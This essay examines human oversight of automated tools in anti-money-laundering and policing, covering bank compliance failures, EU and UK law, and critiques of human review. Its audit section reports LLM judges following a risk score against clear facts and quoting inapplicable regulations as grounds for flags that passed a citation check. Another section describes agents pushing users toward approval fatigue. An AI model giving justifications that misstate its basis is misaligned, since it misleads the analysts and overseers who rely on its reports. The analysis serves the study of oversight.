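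Fowler Oldfield, a gold dealer, opened an account with NatWest in 2011. The bank expected it to turn over about £15 million a year and deposit no cash, but over the next five years it deposited about £365 million, of which £264 million was cash. Cockerill (2021), in *Regina (The Financial Conduct Authority) -v- National Westminster Bank Plc*, her sentencing remarks after the bank pleaded guilty, explained that NatWest's software treated cash paid in through the bank's cash centres as cheques. For most of the relationship, the software had no rules specifically for cheques. One broader rule, which compared activity with past patterns, still applied to these deposits, but it gave more weight to cash, so it underrated deposits mislabelled as cheques.

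The company's risk rating was also wrong. In December 2013 a bulk update of customer records changed it from high to low, possibly because an earlier exercise had reclassified the company from "precious metals" to "wholesale of metals and metal ores", though NatWest could never confirm this. Employees had information that the software lacked. At one site the cash arrived in bin bags that tore under its weight, and staff elsewhere noticed a musty smell, which suggested that the notes had been stored for a long time.

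From July 2017 to January 2023, a faulty setting caused Starling's software to check customers against only 39 of the 3,088 people on a sanctions list, those with British citizenship or residency. At least one person under sanctions opened an account between December 2019 and November 2023.

In the seven months before Starling found the fault, its screening system produced no sanctions alerts for individual customers. That should have looked odd at a bank with millions of customers, but Starling kept no reports on alert volumes, and the FCA found no record that the bank had tested the system. A test using the name of a listed person who lived abroad would have exposed the problem. The system gave the same result whether it had found no match or had checked very little. A police search tool that treats a blocked web page as an empty one has the same flaw.

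### Fewer rules, fewer alerts

Some gaps were deliberate. NatWest at times switched off the rules for cheques, in some cases because they generated too many alerts. TD managers reviewing the list of high-risk countries approved only changes that would not increase false positives, so staff could remove a country that was no longer risky but could not add a new one. In 2020 TD dropped a plan to include Zelle in some of its terrorist financing rules after an analysis predicted too many alerts, and it did not introduce a separate rule until February 2023.

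Managers had a problem because more alerts need more reviewers. TD had a backlog of over 70,000 alerts in 2018. When a senior executive raised concerns the following year, the bank's global head of anti-money laundering proposed, among other things, to "identify opportunities to scale back review or investigative rigor", according to FinCEN. TD later estimated that it would need almost three times as many staff to handle the alerts from a replacement system that covered more payments.

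In the worked example, suppose the bank sets a stricter threshold that halves the false positives but reduces sensitivity from 80 to 60 percent. Reviewers then have over 5,000 fewer alerts to read, but the bank misses 572 laundering payments instead of 396. The bank can measure the time it saves, but its figures don't include the additional payments it misses.

The harm from unreported suspicious transactions sometimes emerges years later. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank between 2019 and 2023, according to the Department of Justice. According to FinCEN, the bank willfully failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions.

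### True alerts that reviewers closed

From November 2013 to June 2016, NatWest's software raised 10 alerts about Fowler Oldfield, and employees made 11 internal reports. None of them led to a SAR about the company until the bank learned that police were investigating it.

The investigators did not have basic information such as the customer's risk rating or the forms that described its business, and they did not ask for it. They relied instead on the relationship manager, who looked after the account and said in response to one report that the activity was "fully explained". Most of the cases went to a new office with inexperienced staff and high turnover, which emphasized closing alerts within 30 days. The investigators also treated each alert separately, so the tenth looked no more serious than the first.

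The investigators dismissed the software's warnings and deferred to a colleague, which is closer to what Parasuraman and Riley call disuse and is not automation bias. Cockerill noted that clearing the alerts also made further ones less likely, because the algorithm learned from experience. Wrongly closing one alert could therefore help cause an error of omission later.

Statistics on false alerts are hard to interpret because a bank usually knows whether an alert led to a suspicious activity report (SAR), but not whether a crime took place. If NatWest had counted every closed alert as a false positive, its count would have included all the alerts it closed on Fowler Oldfield.

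### An audit of an AI pipeline

Developers now propose systems in which several AI agents investigate a transaction and write a justification that cites regulations. An analyst who reads the justification may assume that it explains why the system flagged the transaction. Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in a workshop paper, *Who Makes the Decision?*, on a pipeline that looks for illicit Bitcoin transactions. The pipeline used small open models, with Llama 3.1 8B in the main role, that are well behind the best models of 2026.

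1. One model scored each transaction for risk, and another scored the wallets, or Bitcoin accounts, linked to it.
2. An AI investigator gathered evidence with a limited number of searches.
3. A compliance agent retrieved passages from six regulatory documents.
4. A language model, the AI judge, read the evidence, the passages and the transaction's risk score and gave a verdict.
5. A gate cancelled the judge's flag if the cited passages did not support it.
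6. A fixed rule flagged the case anyway if any linked wallet scored at least 0.90.

The team ran it on 120 cases. Eighty were legitimate transactions, half with high risk scores and half with low ones. The other 40 were "hard cases" linked to wallets with illicit activity, though only eight of these transactions were themselves illicit.

The analysis used Shapley credit to find out which component was responsible for the flags. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised this method in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. It adds the components one at a time and measures how much each changes the chance of a flag. Because the result depends on the order in which they are added, the method averages over every possible order.

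Suppose a rule and a judge would each flag a case alone. Whichever is added first raises the chance of a flag from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a credit of 0.5, averaged over both orders. Now suppose there is only a judge that flags the case and a gate that cancels the flag. If the judge is added first, it raises the chance to 1 and the gate lowers it back to 0. If the gate is added first, neither changes the chance. The judge's average credit is +0.5 and the gate's is −0.5.

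| Cases | Fixed rule | AI judge | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 | +0.554 | +0.119 | −0.087 |
| 80 legitimate transactions | +0.444 | +0.179 | −0.130 |
| 40 hard cases | +0.775 | 0 | 0 |

On average, the pipeline flagged a case 58.7 percent of the time, and the fixed rule accounted for about 94 percent of those flags. The judge flagged only legitimate transactions, and the gate then cancelled most of its flags. An analyst who checked the judge's written reasoning would usually have been reviewing text that did not affect the outcome.

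A high credit doesn't mean that the rule was right. It fired on only four of the eight illicit transactions, and the pipeline as a whole flagged nearly half of the legitimate ones. In a further test on transactions that the risk model had scored as low risk, the rule produced all of the pipeline's flags, which covered 12 of 26 illicit cases and 18 of 48 legitimate ones. That difference could easily be due to chance.

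The fixed rule also helped hide a fault in early runs, when the server cut off long prompts without warning. When Chaughule and colleagues repeated the test with a short prompt limit, the judge returned no verdict in 70 percent of the 120 cases, but the pipeline kept producing flags because the rule didn't depend on the judge. Like Starling's screening, the pipeline could appear to work while an important part of it did nothing.

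The team found a similar split between deciding and explaining in RiskTagger, a published system that labels Ethereum addresses involved in laundering. They replaced the developers' language model with a small one and ran 40 addresses through the system twice with identical inputs. The model's suspicion grade changed for 21 addresses, but almost none of the final labels changed, because a fixed rule converted every grade into the same label.

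They also tested the main pipeline on synthetic bank transfers, of which 0.11 percent were laundering, the same share as in the worked example. The better of their two detectors had an F1 score of 0.075. The hypothetical detector in that example would score about 0.15, so the error rates assumed for it may be too optimistic. In a small test on this data with 20 laundering cases, a substitute for the wallet rule again produced most of the correct flags, six of seven.

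### Whether the judge used the evidence

In another experiment, the researchers gave the judge each of 76 sets of evidence twice, changing only the risk score, from 0.10 to 0.90. They tested four models as the judge. Under the pipeline's own prompt, every model changed its verdict when the score changed on all 24 Bitcoin transactions in the test.

That result is less damning than it seems because the prompt told the judge to match its verdict to a risk tier based on the score, and the dataset describes transactions with anonymous numbers that a language model can't interpret. Relying on a fairly good detector is reasonable when the model can't interpret the other data. With a neutral prompt that called the score an uncertain estimate, results varied widely by model. Llama 70B still followed the score every time, Llama 8B's flag rate rose by 57 percentage points when it was given the higher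 score, and Qwen2.5 14B never flagged anything.

For a more revealing test, the researchers wrote 28 short cases with readable facts. Half of the cases broke a rule, and the researchers sometimes paired them with a score that contradicted the facts. Llama 8B with the pipeline's prompt followed the wrong score in 96 percent of calls, compared with 42 percent for Qwen2.5 14B and 16 percent for Llama 70B. Llama 8B had the facts it needed to catch the error but still followed the score, as a person with automation bias would. The larger Llama model did much better, so a 2026 frontier model might do better still when the evidence is clear. No compliance officer reviewed the cases, and several were easier than real ones because they closely paraphrased the rules they broke.

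The citations were unreliable in a different way. The researchers kept the facts of each case but replaced the relevant regulations with ones that didn't apply. With the score hidden, Llama 8B still flagged 90 percent of the cases that broke a rule. In 50 of its 123 flags under the wrong regulations, it quoted an inapplicable regulation word for word as the basis. The larger Llama 70B did so more often, in 103 of 138. Every such quotation passed the pipeline's citation check, which tested only whether the words appeared in the retrieved text. An analyst would have to read the regulation to check whether it covered the transaction.

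### Why hiding the score was not enough

One remedy is to have the judge decide before it sees the score. A "blind-first" version removed every score from the judge's prompt, ran the fixed rule separately and sent disagreements to a person. In this version, Llama 8B flagged all 120 cases, which suggests it had been using the score to tell them apart.

Qwen2.5 14B was more selective, but it flagged 72 percent of the legitimate transactions with high scores and 37 percent of those with low scores, even though it could no longer see the scores. The investigator had seen the scores while gathering the evidence, and they had influenced its work. The number of wallet searches, the number of failed searches and whether the investigator had reached its step limit helped to reveal the score. A statistical model given only these traces for one high-scoring and one low-scoring transaction could tell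 which was which about 80 percent of the time.

The search for regulations also depended on the score. On the 28 written cases, the pipeline's queries found 14 percent of the relevant passages, while queries based on the facts found 52 percent. To make the judge's decision independent, a bank would have to withhold the score from the investigator and the compliance agent as well.

With Qwen2.5 14B, all eight illicit transactions reached human review in the blind-first version, compared with 45 percent of runs on those cases in the original design. But the share of legitimate transactions that reached human review also rose, from 57 to 73 percent.

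## The case for a human decision on every machine lead

Most police bodies, data protection regulators and legislators hold that software may suggest a lead but a person must decide what to do about it. The British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) says that the police "never rely solely on a machine". *Reflections on Introducing Artificial Intelligence Tools in Support of Anti-Fraud* similarly calls for investigators to review a language model's analysis of seized files "in all cases".

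### The argument

Supporters first point to the suspects these tools help find. According to *Police use of facial recognition*, officers might need two weeks or more to find a suspect by traditional methods, but only hours or minutes with face recognition. In one case, a man had tried to attack a stranger. Police matched CCTV footage of him to a custody photograph taken 14 years earlier and arrested him within 48 hours. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) attributes 962 arrests by the Metropolitan Police in a year to live face recognition, which scans passers-by, but doesn't estimate how many of those people the police would have found anyway.

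Someone has to act on a machine lead before the police detain anyone because of it, so a human check at that point should let them keep the tool's correct leads and discard its mistakes.

The person who checks a lead may also have information that the software lacks. A face search compares images, but an officer can find out that the man at the top of the list was in prison on the night of the burglary. The officer, unlike the software, can also answer for the decision in court. In England and Wales, a constable who arrests someone without a warrant needs reasonable grounds for suspicion, and a court can ask what the constable knew and believed.

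The argument can be set out in five premises and a conclusion:

1. Tools find leads that people would miss.
2. A lead harms nobody until someone acts on it.
3. A person reviewing a lead can detect that it is wrong. **(Factual)**
4. That person will look closely enough to do so. **(Factual)**
5. A named person can weigh context and answer for the decision in court.
6. Therefore, nobody should act on a machine's lead until a person has reviewed it and decided to act.

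Review prevents errors only if reviewers examine leads properly and recognise the wrong ones when they do. Researchers can test both of these factual premises. Suppose a tool produces 100 wrong leads. If reviewers examine 90 percent of them properly and recognise the error in 80 percent of those, they stop 72. If a growing queue means they examine only half properly, they stop 40, even though they are just as good at recognising errors.

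If both factual premises were false, the argument from accountability would still hold, but it would justify much less. A court could question the officer who approved a false match, and the person arrested would know whom to sue, but neither would have kept that person out of custody.

The claim that a lead harms nobody also needs qualifying, because the Home Office accepts that a face search can interfere with the privacy of other people in the database even if no officer acts on the result. Errors of omission also cause harm when nobody acts. In the worked example of the bank, 220 laundering payments raised no alert, so requiring a human decision on every alert would not have brought any of them to a reviewer.

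British police use two checks for retrospective facial recognition, which searches known faces for those most like a face in an earlier image. A trained operator looks through the list the software returns and decides whether anyone on it matches. If so, the operator passes the match to an investigating officer, who compares the images again and considers the other evidence. Forces run more than 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database.

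The National Physical Laboratory tested the software and found that it returned the right person in 99 percent of searches when that person was in the database. When the person is absent, the operator has to recognise that every face on the list is wrong, and the 99 percent figure does not measure how often operators do so. According to *Police use of facial recognition*, having an officer check live matches makes a wrongful arrest "far less likely", but the guide gives no figures for how many errors officers catch.

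### Which tools the AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight compulsory, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk. For the most part, a system's purpose determines its class. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces the list of high-risk purposes, which includes remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in CCTV footage to a database. It also has five entries for law enforcement:

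- assessing a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime
- polygraphs and similar tools
- evaluating the reliability of evidence
- assessing a person's risk of offending or reoffending, so long as the assessment doesn't rest solely on profiling
- profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime.

Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour.

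A supplier can't take a tool off the high-risk list by adding a person to the process. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, explain that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose. The draft treats human oversight as a legal requirement for high-risk systems. It also treats linked components, including agents, as one system when together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a supplier couldn't avoid the high-risk classification by splitting an investigation tool into a search agent, a scoring model and a report writer.

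The draft examples in the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* guidance, read with the annex, give these results for tools like those that police and financial crime units use:

| Purpose of the tool | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Match a face in old footage to a database | Yes |
| Pick out potential suspects from witness descriptions and personal data | Yes |
| Flag social media users for possible extremist affiliation | Yes |
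| Assess the credibility of informants or witnesses | Yes |
| Link crimes into a series by method, place and descriptions | No |
| Find transaction patterns that suggest money laundering | No, unless it assesses personal characteristics |

The distinction between these tools is hard to defend if the aim is a human decision on every lead. The draft excludes crime linkage software because it links incidents and doesn't profile an individual. But the software may use descriptions of suspects, their clothes and their vehicles. If a man admits one burglary and the software links it to nine others, a detective may arrest him because of that link. The detective could still defer to the software, and the distinction wouldn't help the man arrested.

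According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, Recital 59 in the Act's explanatory preamble states that systems for financial intelligence units (FIUs) "carrying out administrative tasks analysing information" under EU anti-money-laundering law should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. This exclusion depends on the task, so it is hard to apply where the FIU belongs to the police, as it does in Finland. The same analyst might use one tool to sort suspicious activity reports and then to build a criminal case against someone named in them.

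Banks mostly fall outside the law enforcement entries because those cover tools used by or for law enforcement authorities. The annex also lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but excludes those that detect financial fraud.

The Act also exempts tools on the list that pose no significant risk, such as software that only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. Tools that profile people don't qualify. Suppliers assess for themselves whether their tools are exempt. Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap here, because a tool meant only to support a human judgement may still steer it if the person over-relies on the output. The Act addresses automation bias in the duties for high-risk systems but not in the tests for exemption from them.

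### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 sets out what suppliers must make possible. According to the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system informs or recommends a decision that a person will take
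- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system.

Remote biometric identification needs a stricter check. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. In the earlier example, a single reviewer let 28 of 100 wrong leads through. If two reviewers each missed 28 percent and their mistakes were independent, about eight would get past both. But if the second reviewer saw the first one's approval and always agreed, 28 would still get through. It therefore matters that the reviewers judge separately, but the article doesn't explain how a police force should ensure this.

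The two-person check doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A police force can't exempt itself, because the exception has to come from a law, but a legislature can remove the check for organisations whose mistakes lead to arrests.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention time, but even a trained officer with full authority can't check much in 30 seconds per match.

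Article 26(10) also requires police who search recorded footage for a particular person suspected or convicted of a crime to get authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. The authorisation must come from a judge, or from an administrative body whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. If the judge or body refuses, the police must stop the search at once and delete the personal data linked to it.

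Police don't need authorisation to make an initial identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. If a camera records a robbery and detectives run the robber's face against custody photographs, that search would probably be exempt. If they then searched a month of station footage for the man they had identified, they would need authorisation. The exemption therefore covers the stage at which a false match can first bring an innocent person into an investigation.

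Whether or not the exception applies, police may not rely solely on the system's output to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone. They must also record each use in the police file and submit annual reports on their use of these systems. Article 26 doesn't require those reports to state how often reviewers rejected a match, which would be some evidence of whether they were checking the matches.

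None of these duties applies yet. The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. For high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery, they apply from 2 August 2028.

### Decisions based solely on automated processing

EU data protection law already restricts decisions made without human involvement. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, which covers police use of personal data, requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. A law may authorise exceptions, but it must give the person affected at least the right to human intervention.

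Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a similar rule for banks and most other organisations. It allows solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

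Both provisions concern decisions, and a lead often comes well before one. Putting a man's name on a list of people to look into may have no legal effect, while arresting him does. An officer usually approves the arrest, so on paper that decision isn't solely automated.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that lenders used to decide on loans. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender makes the final choice. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still be taking automated decisions under the GDPR.

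The same reasoning could apply to a bank that closes almost every account above a certain risk score. Even if an employee approved each closure, a court could find that the score had determined the outcome. How much the employee actually influenced the decision would then be a legal question, and the bank would need evidence that staff sometimes reach a different conclusion.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

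The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes this test explicit. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act leaves "meaningful human involvement" largely undefined and lets ministers specify by regulation what counts. It can sensibly be read to mean review by a person with the authority, time, information and competence to change the outcome.

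In Alvi Choudhury's arrest, a person approved the false match. On that reading, whether this involvement was meaningful would depend on what that person saw, how long they had and whether they could readily have rejected the match.

The Act also relaxed the old rules by letting organisations make many significant decisions by machine alone if they tell the person affected, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone.

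Parallel rules for the police exempt a force from those safeguards in some cases, for example where they would prejudice an investigation. The force must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Human review may therefore come only after the machine's output has affected someone, but the argument for human decisions requires it to come before.

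Face recognition may get its own legislation. The Home Office described the current legal basis as a patchwork of common law, data protection and human rights law, and its consultation, which closed in February 2026, asked whether some uses should need approval from a senior officer or an independent body. Computer Weekly reported that Scottish ministers were still watching Westminster develop the new framework that summer.

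### Intelligence analysts

The AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for national security, and the GDPR doesn't cover national security work. Intelligence agencies therefore rely mainly on national law and their own policies. In the UK, a separate part of the Data Protection Act 2018 restricts when the intelligence services can make entirely automated decisions that significantly affect someone.

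American analysts must meet the standards in Directive 203 whether or not software helped them, so they need to know where each claim in an AI-written paragraph came from. The intelligence community's 2020 AI ethics framework also asks agencies to consider where a person should exercise judgement and who is accountable for the result.

A White House framework issued in October 2024 barred agencies from circulating analysis based solely on AI output without a warning telling readers so. This is weaker than requiring a human decision, because an agency could comply just by labelling the report. The reader would then have to check it, probably with less access to the sources than an analyst would have had.

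### Whether awareness is enough

The AI Act requires suppliers to enable human overseers to be aware of automation bias, but Skitka's experiment suggested that awareness may not prevent it. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that suppliers may treat the duty as only a duty to notify. A supplier could add a paragraph about automation bias to the manual and do nothing more.

The duty would also be hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision rarely proves bias. A controlled comparison of many decisions would be slow and expensive for a court. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might examine the training materials or use time stamps to see how long reviewers spent on each case.

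Even then, the court may not know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a recruitment tool whose supplier promises that the tool will select women at no less than 80 percent of the rate for men. If it selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75 percent, below the supplier's threshold. But a reviewer could still judge the selection fair, and discrimination law doesn't simply adopt that threshold. A court reviewing an investigator's approval of a risk score may face the same difficulty, since there may be no agreed correct score to compare it with.

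Laux and Ruschemeier reply that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a warning that changes nothing shouldn't satisfy it. On their reading, suppliers must take measures that make automation bias less likely. They would extend this duty to the organisations that use the tools, since Article 26 already requires those organisations to provide competent and properly supported reviewers.

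This reading is plausible, but suppliers could dispute it because Article 14 requires them to enable awareness "as appropriate and proportionate" and does not state how many errors reviewers must catch. Suppliers could also overcorrect by designing tools that encourage reviewers to reject good leads. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may implicitly favour such mistakes because they leave people in control. In a murder inquiry, though, wrongly rejecting a match could leave the killer free.

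They propose that the technical standards supporting the Act refer to current research on automation bias, so that suppliers must keep up with what works. Testing each oversight arrangement directly for the bias might give the best evidence, but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies would impose that burden on every high-risk system.

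## The case that human review is a weak safeguard

The case for requiring a human decision on every lead depends on reviewers looking closely at a machine's output and recognising when it is wrong. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that people are mostly poor at this and that requiring it anyway causes its own harm. He surveyed 41 documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance and manuals for risk assessment tools, and compared their requirements for reviewers with research on how people use algorithms.

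### What the policies ask of people

Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. An organisation can satisfy the letter of such a rule by having someone click "approve". Most of these laws also let people ask for a human review afterwards, but by then the decision has affected them, and they may not know they can ask.

Another fourteen rely on staff's discretion to overrule the tool. Green objects that this permission doesn't help staff see when to use it. Police in London, for example, judged live face recognition matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges erred in the other direction, which is evidence of bad review but not of automation bias. They often overrode a tool's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and they were often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same score.

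The last seven documents call for "meaningful" oversight. None defines it precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the tool, understand how it works, and weigh its output against everything else they know. Green argues that most reviewers in high-stakes work can already disagree with the tool. Explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and automation bias persists after training. The criteria also leave out time to do the review, and a reviewer can do little without it.

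Green explains how he chose the policies but not how he chose the studies, and much of his evidence comes from bail and sentencing. His evidence is a good reason to expect little from a review process that nobody has tested, but a weaker reason to think that review by investigators must fail.

### How the requirement can protect a bad tool

Green thinks a rule that requires human review is worse than useless if reviewers catch few errors, because the promise of review persuades legislators, courts and the public to accept tools they would otherwise reject.

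In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS at sentencing. The program predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court had doubts about its accuracy and fairness, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the sentence in the case because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. If a score may not change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does change sentences, the court's reassurance no longer holds.

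He infers the legitimising effect from what courts and agencies say in defence of their tools. He doesn't show that a particular agency would have rejected a tool if nobody had promised human review, which would be much harder to establish.

His remedy is to make the agency prove its case before it uses the tool. The agency would first write a report that answers two questions:

1. Is the algorithm suitable for this decision at all? Some uses should be off limits. For the rest, the answer depends on how far the decision needs individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is.
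2. Can people oversee it? The agency needs experimental evidence that staff who use the tool decide better than staff without it, and a plan to monitor them after launch.

The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires this kind of approval from its city council for surveillance technology. Green would still let an algorithm make most or all of a decision if the decision needs little judgement and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests.

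Under this rule, a British police force would have to test how its officers use a tool as well as the tool itself. The approval stage is harder to apply to intelligence agencies, which keep their tools secret, and to banks, which have no electorate. An oversight committee or a regulator would have to stand in for the public.

### Who takes the blame

The last step in the argument is that, after a mistake, blame can fall on the people who used the system rather than on those who built it or chose it. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a face match that was clearly wrong, the first known case of its kind in the United States. The three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the department's leaders had chosen to use the system, and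 the chief had admitted, according to Green, that it was wrong 96 percent of the time.

Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generators, so operators had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They shut off pumps that were feeding water to the cooling system, and over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed the accident on human error.

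Operators don't always take the blame. When the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians had almost no way of knowing about the fault, and that investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became public. She is writing about public blame, not legal liability.

Her idea fits some investigators better than others, depending on what they could see and do. Officers who can compare a photograph with CCTV footage, as in Alvi Choudhury's case, have more control than the operators at Three Mile Island had, so they deserve some of the blame. The idea fits better where an analyst must approve an AI agent's report on the tractor dealer Peter Hale without a log of the agent's searches. Banks can also face penalties themselves, as TD Bank, NatWest and Starling did.

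### Minutes per alert

Much of what Green describes as a limit of human judgement may be a limit of staffing. Consider a hypothetical bank whose software raises 1,200 alerts a day and whose 20 analysts each have six hours a day to review them. That allows six minutes per alert. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, the analysts can properly check only 360 alerts a day, or 30 percent, and the bank would need 67 analysts to check them all.

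In practice the analysts would glance at every alert and study whatever looked suspicious. At two minutes each, the glances would take 2,400 minutes and leave time for 240 full checks. If 8.1 percent of alerts are true, as in the earlier example, that is about 97 of the 1,200, so the full checks could cover all of them. But analysts would have to pick them out after two minutes on each alert, which is barely enough to read the score and the summary on the screen. If they pick out 70 percent, they close the other 29 true alerts each day after only a glance, and hiring more people for the full checks would not recover any of those.

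A new rule that added 400 alerts would cut the average review time per alert from six minutes to four and a half. Quotas make it harder for analysts to vary their pace. An analyst who must clear 60 alerts a day and spends an hour on each of two difficult ones has about four minutes for each of the others. In a face search, the time may be only seconds, since an operator with five minutes to review a list of 20 faces has 15 seconds for each.

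### Penalties and lost practice

Reviewers also have personal reasons to agree with a tool. If an officer rejects a face match and the man turns out to be the burglar, the file will show that the officer overruled a correct match. If the officer approves a false match, the mistake may never be discovered, and if it is, the officer can at least say that the software suggested the man.

Procedures can also push reviewers toward agreeing with the algorithm. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which uses an algorithm to help screen reports of child abuse and neglect, has required written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides. This discourages careless overrides, but if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes 15 minutes, an analyst with six minutes per alert will tend to agree.

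These pressures don't always lead reviewers to agree with the machine. NatWest's investigators were under pressure to close alerts quickly and dismissed the software's warnings about Fowler Oldfield. The American judges may have been more afraid of being blamed for a crime by someone they had released than for an unnecessary detention. Reviewers probably lean towards whichever choice causes them the least trouble, and managers largely decide which choice that is.

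Loss of skill takes longer to show. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people with the rare, difficult cases while taking away the practice that would prepare them. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern about junior staff in general that Marina Ahmad raised about new police officers. A level 1 analyst at a bank learns what a normal hair salon's account looks like by reviewing hundreds of routine cases. If software closes those cases, the bank may later have investigators who have never seen them. Reid and colleagues describe this risk but don't measure it.

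### When the machine is an agent

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents make these problems worse, because supervising an agent wears down the abilities needed to supervise it.

The person who has to police an agent usually also wants its results. The agent produces plans, searches and messages faster than anyone can read them, and it repeatedly prompts the person for permission to continue. After enough requests, people stop reading what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. They also do less of the underlying work and become worse at judging it.

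They also describe a feedback loop. Developers may count a user's approval as success and train the next version on it. If tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training will favour confident, skimmable reports even if nobody intends it, and those reports are harder to review well.

The position paper reports no new experiment. Its evidence comes from older research on automation and from recent studies of people using language models. In one study, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. In another, people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity, but this does not show that a detective will miss a false match. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a blog and a Reddit post about how tedious it is to supervise agents. These accounts suggest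 that approval fatigue is real, but they don't show how many errors reviewers miss because of it.

None of their cases comes from policing, intelligence or financial crime. Investigators may be worse off than programmers, who can run the code to see whether it works, because no such test would tell an analyst that an agent had followed the wrong Peter Hale. Mitchell and colleagues reject the idea that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results to evaluate while an agent takes actions that someone must authorise as it runs. Investigators may be better off in this respect if their agent only searches and drafts, since it is then closer to a search engine and an analyst can review its log afterwards at an ordinary pace.

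### Replies to the argument

Trained staff may do better than laboratory volunteers, but experience evidently doesn't guarantee good review. Green cites an evaluation of Allegheny County's tool which found that staff overrode many of its errors. But he also cites a study in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse, which fits what Parasuraman and Manzey found about experts.

A weak check may also be better than none. In the earlier example, reviewers properly examined only half of 100 wrong leads but still stopped 40. Green would answer that this is the wrong comparison if the force got the tool only by promising review, since without that promise the force would have had neither the tool nor the other 60 errors. That is a fair point, but detectives without the tool also arrest innocent people and miss offenders, and the comparison should include those mistakes.

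Reviewers also reject good leads. Suppose that 90 of 100 leads are right, and that reviewers stop four of the ten wrong ones but throw out nine of the right ones. Review then reduces the number of correct outcomes from 90 to 85. A police force might still want the reviewers, because they cut the number of innocent people under suspicion from ten to six. Whether a weak check is worth having therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

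The third reply is that units can improve poor review. Green accepts that this is an open empirical question and mentions one promising method, in which reviewers decide before they see the tool's answer. Mitchell and colleagues would add planted errors, enforced breaks and an end to output targets. But Green doubts that such measures can fully solve the problem. Agencies buy tools because the tools predict better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot the tools' mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction.

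This argument is convincing when the reviewer has only the information the software had, such as the same two photographs. It is much less convincing when an officer can check a prison record, because that doesn't require comparing faces better than the software does.

### Findings that would decide the matter

Researchers could test Green's argument against the replies by planting wrong outputs among correct ones and having trained officers or analysts review them at their normal pace of work. If these professionals rejected most of the wrong outputs, the first step of Green's argument would fail for that task. If they did little better than students, the reply about training would fail.

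To find out whether a weak check is better than none, researchers would have to compare the tool alone, people alone and the two together, and count both the bad leads that reviewers stop and the good ones they reject. They would also need to record how reviewers caught the errors. If reviewers caught them mainly through separate evidence, such as phone records, units should give them time to gather it, because a second look at the same image would add little.

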